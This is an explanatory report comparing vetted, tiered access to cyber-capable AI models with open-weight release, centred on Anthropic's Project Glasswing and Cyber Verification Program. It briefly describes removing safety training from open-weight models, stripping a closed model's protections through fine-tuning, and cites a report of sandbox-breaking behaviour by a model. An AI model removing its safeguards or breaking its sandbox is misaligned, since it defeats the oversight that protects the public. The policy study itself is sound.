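# Vetted and tiered access to advanced AI for defenders, compared with open release

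## What vetted access is and what it is an alternative to

Under vetted access, the developer of an AI model gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Developers use it for abilities they consider too dangerous for the general public but too useful to withhold entirely, especially the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The main alternative is to publish the model itself so that anyone can download and run it.

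In computer security, a model that can find vulnerabilities, or flaws that an intruder could use, is helpful for both protection and attack. If it finds a flaw in a hospital's software, it can help the hospital's engineers write a patch that removes the flaw, but it can also help a thief write an exploit, a working way to abuse it. A capability that serves both purposes is called dual use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives dual use as the reason the company blocks most security work in the versions of its Claude models that it sells to everybody.

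Penetration testers are especially hard to tell apart from attackers, because they attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses. The wording of a request cannot prove that they have permission. Vetted access tries to solve this by having the developer check the person or organisation before answering more of their requests.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights has released an open-weight model. The alternative is a hosted model, where the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud provider and users send requests over a network.

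Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains the difference between open release and controlled access by treating model weights as both information and a tool. People who have the weights can inspect, copy and pass them on, but a host can keep the weights and let people use the model only in certain ways. He argues that sharing only part of the information achieves little, because no partial release allows the good uses alone. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT in 2019 without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot.

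Hosting matters so much because it lets the developer keep safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful work. Some are part of the weights, as when a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others run outside the model, mainly classifiers, which are automatic filters that read requests and answers and block some of them. Both kinds let some attackers through and stop some honest programmers. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifier and retrain the weights until the model stops refusing.

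Retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, collect the evidence, including an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain argue for tiered access, but they also cite a team that stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on a small set of examples. Hosting a model therefore doesn't guarantee that its protections will hold, but it has the advantage that the provider can notice such an attempt and cut the user off.

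### The release choices

A developer with a dangerous capability has roughly four options. The table gives them from the most closed to the most open.

| Release choice | Who can use the capability | Who can watch its use | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that pass a check | The developer, if it stores prompts and answers | Yes, for one user or for all |
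| General release with safeguards | Anyone with an account, within what the safeguards allow | The developer, if it stores prompts and answers | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with the file and suitable hardware | Only whoever runs the copy | No |

Internal use keeps the capability from attackers only as long as nobody steals the weights, and defenders elsewhere benefit only if the developer does the work for them. Under vetted access, watching for misuse depends on data retention, meaning that the developer stores prompts and answers. Many security teams dislike this because their prompts may describe their own weak points. Anthropic requires retention in its programme for security professionals, but organisations already approved to use certain models without it can continue to do so until customer-controlled storage is ready, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic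 loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). OpenAI's more permissive models may come with limits on use without retention, especially where customers reach them through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Withdrawing a user's access stops further use, but it does not take back an exploit that the user has already written.

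Anthropic says that ordinary defenders can still use its public models to review code, patch known problems, sort security alerts and find vulnerabilities in source code they own. The order in the table therefore applies only to the number of people served. A public model with strict classifiers reaches far more users than a vetted one, but lets each of them do less.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up every means of control over the copies. According to Toh and Jain, a host can monitor use after release, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. None of this works on a file that someone else holds. Safety tests of the original model also lose much of their value, because others can alter it and distribute untested versions. Toh and Jain acknowledge that open weights have real benefits: private use on one's own machines,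 adaptation to neglected languages and fields, independent auditing, and less dependence on a few companies.

For dangerous capabilities, vetted access in practice means access to a hosted model. In principle, a developer could also send the weights only to people it has checked. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats gating as a separate decision that a developer can add to both hosted and downloadable models, but calls it unreliable for downloads because recipients can share the file. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

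### Four ways to gate a capability

Once a developer has decided to vet its users, it still has to decide what exactly stands behind the gate.

The bluntest method is to withhold the whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through an invitation programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June a general release would need safeguards "that we have yet to develop". Withholding does not depend on a classifier that a clever prompt might defeat, but it also denies people the model's other abilities, including those unrelated to security. It also only delays wider access to such capabilities. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable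 models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

A finer method is to run one model with different classifiers for different users. Anthropic does this in its Cyber Verification Program, which had run for about six months when the company expanded it in October 2026 and gave it three tiers of access. The company tested the arrangement on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each setting. For a user without vetted access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the tier for protective work, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, which also permits authorised attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

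ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeds 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards, practically the same as the 34 in 50 under Red Team Access. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but the classifiers made practically no difference on this benchmark. Any remaining protection has to come from vetting and from monitoring afterwards. The test measures how much attacking the classifiers let through, but not how often they interrupt a Defense Access user who is doing permitted work. All the figures come from Anthropic.

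A developer can also train a more permissive variant of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work. It refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model and adds binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI reserves it for the highest tiers of its programme, while users who have passed a simpler check get the ordinary models with fewer interruptions. A developer can switch a classifier on or off for each account, but a permissive variant is a second set of weights that it has to train, test and protect from theft.

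The last method gives users only finished output, with no access to the model. Shevlane gives an early example from biology. DeepMind gave researchers its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, but not the model itself. In security, the clearest example is OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened in October 2026 to maintainers of open-source software, the publicly available code that much other software depends on. Anthropic runs the scan and sends the maintainers a report on each suspected flaw, with steps to reproduce it and, where possible, a proposed fix. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reports that the company's strongest models, including Claude Mythos, produce the reports and that no human checks the reports before they are sent.

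This makes vetting much simpler. The maintainers never write a prompt, so Anthropic only has to establish that they really maintain the project, not judge what they might ask for. The output also appears usable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version, and that only one was invalid, according to Anthropic. Of the rest, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure and 11 were real but duplicated other findings. Maintainers still have to check and rank the reports themselves, and Anthropic aims the service at teams that can already keep up with such reports. A report that explains how to trigger an unpatched flaw is also dangerous if it reaches the wrong person.

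Developers combine these methods and move between them. Anthropic has merged Project Glasswing into its tiered programme, so a Mythos model now has classifiers as well as restricted access. By 1 December 2026, a newer version, Mythos 5.2, was running on Amazon's cloud for the US government, available only to American public-sector security teams that had passed Anthropic's checks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

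### Where the idea came from

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the general approach structured access. It needs use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from getting around the use controls by altering or rebuilding the model. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which the company offered only over a network, with some uses allowed, some forbidden and the rest reviewed case by case. He already mentioned tiered access for different types of user.

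Solaiman, of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She agrees that closed release reduces the risk of misuse, but unlike Shevlane, she emphasizes that it concentrates power in a few rich companies and that restricting access leaves the critical decisions with them.

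Shevlane had anticipated the objection, and replied that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives nobody a say over how others use it. He argued that those who want to share control over how others use a model should put access decisions under governments or independent bodies. This is a good argument against the claim that openness is democratic in itself, but a weaker defence of schemes in which the company still decides.

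In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a version of the idea called differential access, which aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers as well as preventing misuse. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches developers can take, depending on how risky a capability is. Under "promote access", they share lower-risk capabilities widely and encourage defenders to adopt them. Under "manage access", they control the distribution of medium-risk capabilities and give certain defenders priority. Under "deny by default", they restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a select few. That group still includes some defenders, so the approach differs from keeping a model secret.

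### Three tests for a scheme

A scheme that tries to tell defenders from attackers can fail by admitting a criminal or by turning away an honest applicant, and measures against one failure tend to worsen the other. Checking identity is also easier than checking purpose. A passport shows who someone is, but not what they intend or who will be using the account next month.

A scheme also has to reach enough defenders during their head start, the period before attackers can get an equivalent capability, because defenders who get access later gain little. Defenders also need to turn that access into protection. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the originators of differential access object that neither Anthropic's release to a small group nor OpenAI's broader distribution comes with a concrete plan for doing this where the need is greatest. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber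 Strategy with Differential Access* adds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved in the early schemes than large technology firms. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

The remaining test is whether a scheme treats applicants fairly. A fair scheme publishes its criteria, applies them alike to large and small organisations, and excludes people only for reasons connected with the risk. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says the company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools, nor reserve them for "the Fortune 50". Anthropic does not admit individual researchers to Red Team Access, however good their record, and reviews applicants for its least restricted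 tier together with the US government. Both rules may be prudent, but a freelance tester or a power company outside the United States could reasonably ask which risk they address.

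## Project Glasswing: access by invitation

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its invitation programme for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Fortune (2026) had already reported the model's existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. In the draft, the company called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that more models like it would follow and that defenders would struggle to keep up.

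### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at security to its general ability to write code and reason about it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

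A third example shows more clearly why the company was worried. The model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, and chained them together so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering. The maintainers have since patched the flaws in all three examples, but a model that can write working exploits as well as find flaws saves an attacker much of the work.

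Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to block such use, and planned to test new ones first on a less dangerous Opus model. Logan Graham of Anthropic said in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic unveils new cybersecurity effort amid Iranian digital threat* that the Glasswing model was the first one good enough to make the company "approach release in a very different way".

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and calls the launch "a fantastic PR move". If he is right, withholding the model gained defenders little, because attackers could have used a different one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, cites two outside tests that count against him, though Anthropic chose which tests to cite. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview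 was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. XBOW, a security company, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" at exploiting websites.

In the same update, Anthropic conceded that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, although they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting them. This narrows the disagreement, because the company was mainly withholding the ability to find the hardest flaws and turn them into attacks.

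### Choosing the partners

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model on their own code and on open-source code, and Anthropic expected them to look for flaws, test compiled programs and run penetration tests.

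Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word. At these prices, a job in which the model reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $3,750, a large sum for a volunteer but not for a bank. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

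The company explained its selection rule more fully on 2 June, when it invited about 150 more organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), all partners have code on which a successful attack "could be catastrophic". For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it made these estimates. The figure is a rule of thumb rather than a strict threshold, because it applies only to "most" partners.

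The rule is based on how many people depend on an organisation's code, not on the organisation's size. A small nonprofit whose software runs inside other companies' products could qualify, while a large retailer might not. Many of the new partners were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code for many other organisations. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included industries that Anthropic said were underrepresented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

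The two groups totalled about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, according to Anthropic. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. One bank used the model to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

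These accounts reach the public mostly through Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is a partial exception. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla had already published its own result. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, because the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

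Anthropic published much larger totals in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The 10,000 from May also left out less serious flaws, so the comparable count roughly tripled while the number of partners roughly quadrupled.

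The count of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. This might be correct if the surveyed partners resemble the others, but if those with the most to report were the most likely to take part, multiplying their results would exaggerate the total. Outsiders also cannot check the count, because most of the flaws are in the partners' own code and the partners have good reasons to keep the details private. CNA gives no number of patches for comparison.

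### Why fixing lags behind finding

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix. For open-source software, the model first produces a candidate, which is either a crash or a guess that something is wrong. An outside security firm then tries to reproduce the problem and judges whether it is real and how serious it is. Next, the firm or Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainers have to understand the report, decide whether they agree, write a patch that does not break anything else, and release it. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to update their copy.

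Mythos Preview made the first step much faster. It can help with some of the others, and many partners use it to write patches, but people still have to check its work. By May, the security firms and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were both real and of high or critical severity. Without this review, maintainers would have had to sort out the false and overrated findings themselves.

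Delay at any of these steps is dangerous. By convention, researchers who discover a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner, so that users have time to update. This is safe only if attackers don't discover the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic warns that models of this class greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, which makes every day of delay riskier. In the short run, defenders could know about many flaws that they have no time to fix.

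Companies can patch their own code fairly quickly. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. Anthropic says these businesses were faster because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from strangers.

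Those volunteers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports before Glasswing's arrived. A high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic they had very little capacity left, and some asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Others asked for everything the model had found, even if no human had reviewed it, and Anthropic agreed. It had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports by late May and nearly 5,000 by early October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

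Many of the reports that maintainers received described the same bugs. In November, Anthropic's count of reports sent directly to maintainers fell to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting the many duplicates it found among its own findings, as well as some findings it had withdrawn. The October and November figures may not cover exactly the same reports, but the drop suggests that perhaps a third of the unreviewed reports were repeats or mistakes. When two reports describe the same bug differently, the maintainer has to work out that they match.

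### How many flaws have patches

The best public data on patches, which Anthropic publishes on a dashboard, cover only its own scans of open-source projects, not the partners' findings. Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on open-source security, preserves the counts of reports and patches from 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those from 2 November.

| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
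|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched after a report | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with patches has doubled, but it is still low. In May, the share was higher for serious flaws, with 75 of 530 patched, or 14 per cent. Anthropic said the numbers might look worse than the reality because maintainers were still within the 90-day window and some of them fix flaws without announcing it. The first reason applied much less by November. The second still applies, so the count of 629 is probably too low. However, the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

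The patch rate across all candidates is much lower, under 2 per cent, but this is a poor measure of maintainers' work because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. By November, human reviewers at outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. Some of the rest are duplicates, but the company says that many others are real flaws that it has not had the capacity to report.

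Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has published the most detailed criticism of these numbers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings behind the dashboard. He finds just 15 new fixes there between early September and early November and concludes that progress has stalled, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Garrity had already pointed out in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), that the ledger and the dashboard disagreed. Anthropic keeps most details of a finding out of the ledger until its disclosure window closes, which might explain part of the gap. Until the company reconciles the two, the number of patches remains uncertain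 by a factor of about three.

Garrity's figures also don't measure Glasswing as a whole, despite his title. They leave out fixes that partners such as Cisco and Microsoft made in their own products, where patching is likely to be fastest. The number of flaws exploited is an unsuitable test of the programme. Garrity notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he traces to Anthropic, but a low number could mean either that the flaws were trivial or that the programme worked and maintainers fixed them before anyone attacked.

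His evidence on severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The gap matters for the headline totals because maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, a direct consequence of the queue.

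People also disagree about what counts as a "real" flaw. Garrity wonders how Anthropic's rate of valid findings could rise to 94.2 per cent while duplicates were piling up. It could because Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, along with bugs that exist but that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because the faulty code is not normally reachable. A security firm can therefore call a finding valid and a maintainer can reject it without either being careless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the case of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and published results for 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were of low severity. According to VulnCheck, the other nine were still waiting for a decision.

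Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had a much better experience. He told Help Net Security that AI reports from before Glasswing were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even without human review. He especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, which an engineer can run to confirm right away that the flaw is real. The two projects show that the same kind of report can save time for one team and waste it for another, though two are too few to support a general conclusion.

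Schneier complained in June that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The company partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding in the ledger. A hash is a short code computed from the full description, and it would change if anyone altered that description. Once the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic wrote the description before publishing the hash, but not that the flaw is serious or has been fixed. There is no such public ledger for the 129,000 flaws in the partners' survey.

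### Results instead of the model

Inviting more organisations would not have removed the bottleneck, and every new user with direct access was another possible source of misuse. In August, Anthropic began offering the model's outputs to organisations that could not have access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can write prompts and steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a specific product such as a patch or a security alert.

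The first route was Claude Security, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*. Older scanners look for known patterns of bad code, but Claude follows how data moves through a program and how its parts interact. From 21 August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run these scans on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The customer selects the code to scan, and the model lists suspected flaws, each with a category, a severity rating, a confidence level and a suggested fix. For help writing the patch, the customer has to use whichever ordinary Claude model they already pay for. A person has to approve every change.

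This gives a company much of the benefit of Mythos without letting it ask for an exploit. But the protection holds only if customers scan their own code. Anthropic says that Claude Security is for code that customers own, but does not explain in its announcement how it checks this.

The second route was through other companies' security products. A hospital that already buys a tool to sort alerts or repair vulnerabilities could get a version that runs Mythos 5 in the background for that one task. The hospital's staff would see only the tool's output, and Anthropic and the vendor would both watch for abuse. In August this was still mostly a plan, with the products "coming soon". This route could reach organisations without their own security researchers, although they would depend on the vendor to build the tool well and price it fairly.

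Anthropic set up the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source projects. The money comes as credits for using Claude, and the company planned to begin with a small number of large grants. The grants support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Credits cover the computing needed to automate work, but they do not pay maintainers for their time, which the earlier stages of Glasswing had shown to be scarce. The $4 million in cash from April was better suited to that problem but much smaller.

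In October the company added the Cyber Mission, an initiative with two main parts. One is OSS Scanner, the free service that sends maintainers reports no human has checked. Maintainers of established and important projects apply by submitting a configuration file and an isolated test environment, and Infobae reports that 116 applications had arrived by the announcement. Some features seem designed for overworked teams. Help Net Security says maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports at any time. The usual 90-day deadline does not apply unless Anthropic later confirms a flaw through its ordinary process.

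These features give maintainers more control over the flow of reports, but they also shift checking from Anthropic's paid reviewers to the maintainers. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by that point, and keeping the rest in a queue would have left real flaws unfixed. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for well-staffed projects, but volunteers who can barely keep up gain less from it.

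Another way around the bottleneck is to reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach, since a single change can protect against many undiscovered flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for needlessly exposed code. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code without proving who they were, although the feature it belonged to was off by default. After Anthropic reported its findings, the OpenSSH developers released a version in which strangers can no longer reach about 20 per cent of the code. Anthropic plans to add the method to OSS Scanner.

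The Cyber Mission's other part, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, is for power grids, water systems, transport and similar services. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* explains that their operators often cannot shut down a system to update it, so known flaws stay unpatched for years. The operators also rely on a few outside providers to install patches, so Anthropic gives these providers access to its strongest models and sends engineers to help on site. The first 11 providers include the industrial companies Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture, and industrial security specialists such as Dragos. This part of Anthropic's effort deals most directly with the last step, getting a fix onto the machines that need it, but no results are public yet.

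### Large organisations first

The most common complaint about Glasswing is that it helped those who needed help least. HaystackID, a legal technology company, writes in its newsletter that defenders outside the programme "inherit the threat model without the tool". The first list of partners supports the complaint, since it consisted mostly of some of the world's richest technology companies. Power, water and healthcare were not properly represented until June.

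Anthropic chose these organisations because their software is so widely used. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, every hospital and town council that uses their products can benefit without using Mythos. If only 50 organisations can have access, choosing the ones whose code the most people depend on will probably protect more people than choosing 50 hospitals. Large companies also have enough engineers to act on thousands of findings, and that capacity turned out to matter more than the ability to find flaws.

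But the argument applies only to flaws in shared software. It does not cover a program that a water company wrote for itself ten years ago, or a badly configured network. A hospital also benefits only once it installs the update, and small organisations with few technical staff are often slow to do so. A scanning product or a provider who visits the site may help them more than a better version of Windows, and Anthropic did not offer these on Mythos-class models until August and October.

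Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice of partners. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that the June expansion coincided roughly with a confidential filing for a share offering and a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. It argues that Glasswing ties some of the world's most important institutions to Anthropic's models and tools. The best partners for public safety could also be the best customers, so this interest does not show that Anthropic chose wrongly, but it is a reason for someone other than the seller to choose. Anthropic partly agreed at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the right home for such work.

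By October the company had still not handed the programme to such a body. Instead, it moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which other organisations can apply to join.

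## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: access by application

Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, but its Cyber Verification Program takes applications. The company publishes most of the criteria, so an outsider can predict fairly well who will get in and where other applicants will fail.

The programme began in mid-April 2026, shortly after Glasswing. According to Anthropic, it was free at first, had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. AppSec Santa (2026), a website on application security, publishes one researcher's account of joining in those early weeks. Claude blocked the researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic approved the application that afternoon. The rebuilt programme of 6 October covers much more dangerous work, for which Anthropic requires far more proof.

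### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. An organisation that applies for Mythos is therefore asking Anthropic to relax the safeguards on a model it can already buy as Fable.

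This arrangement dates from 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, two months after it had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that requests Fable's classifiers flag as high-risk go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The user usually still gets a reply, but from a model that is less able to do harm and has its own cyber safeguards. In Fable 5.2, the classifiers divert requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and some searches for flaws in compiled programs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*.

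The price of Mythos has also fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable. A job that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million now costs $1,200, about a third of its price on Mythos Preview.

Every tier of the programme includes the recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, and higher tiers have looser classifiers. For some teams the classifiers may matter more than the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3 per cent. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, which would raise both scores. However, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic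 that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

### What each tier permits

The programme is for people whose security work the classifiers keep interrupting. The table gives the main rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood at the start of December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
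|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
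| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Roughly, Defense Access lets people study attacks and Red Team Access lets them carry attacks out. The two overlap when someone has to confirm a flaw. Defense Access covers "validation", but the surest way to validate a flaw is often to exploit it, and exploit development falls under Red Team Access.

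Specialized Access is for systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and name the tasks they cannot do under Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. Owning a power station is not enough to qualify, because most operators only need to defend their systems.

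Existing Glasswing members did not have to meet this standard. Anthropic had chosen them because so many people depended on their code, and it moved them to Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without a new review for the models they already used. A member that makes browsers can therefore have this access without ever testing a power grid, even though a new applicant has to prove that it does such testing.

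In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule doesn't catch attackers who leave their intent unstated. Under Red Team Access, classifiers still block certain actions as they happen, including tests of high-risk safety systems. Approval for cyber work does not change the biology safeguards.

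### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic mainly checks identity for Defense Access. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe their security work. Help Net Security reports that individual researchers should have a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant really is a testing team, and the evidence depends on the kind of organisation:

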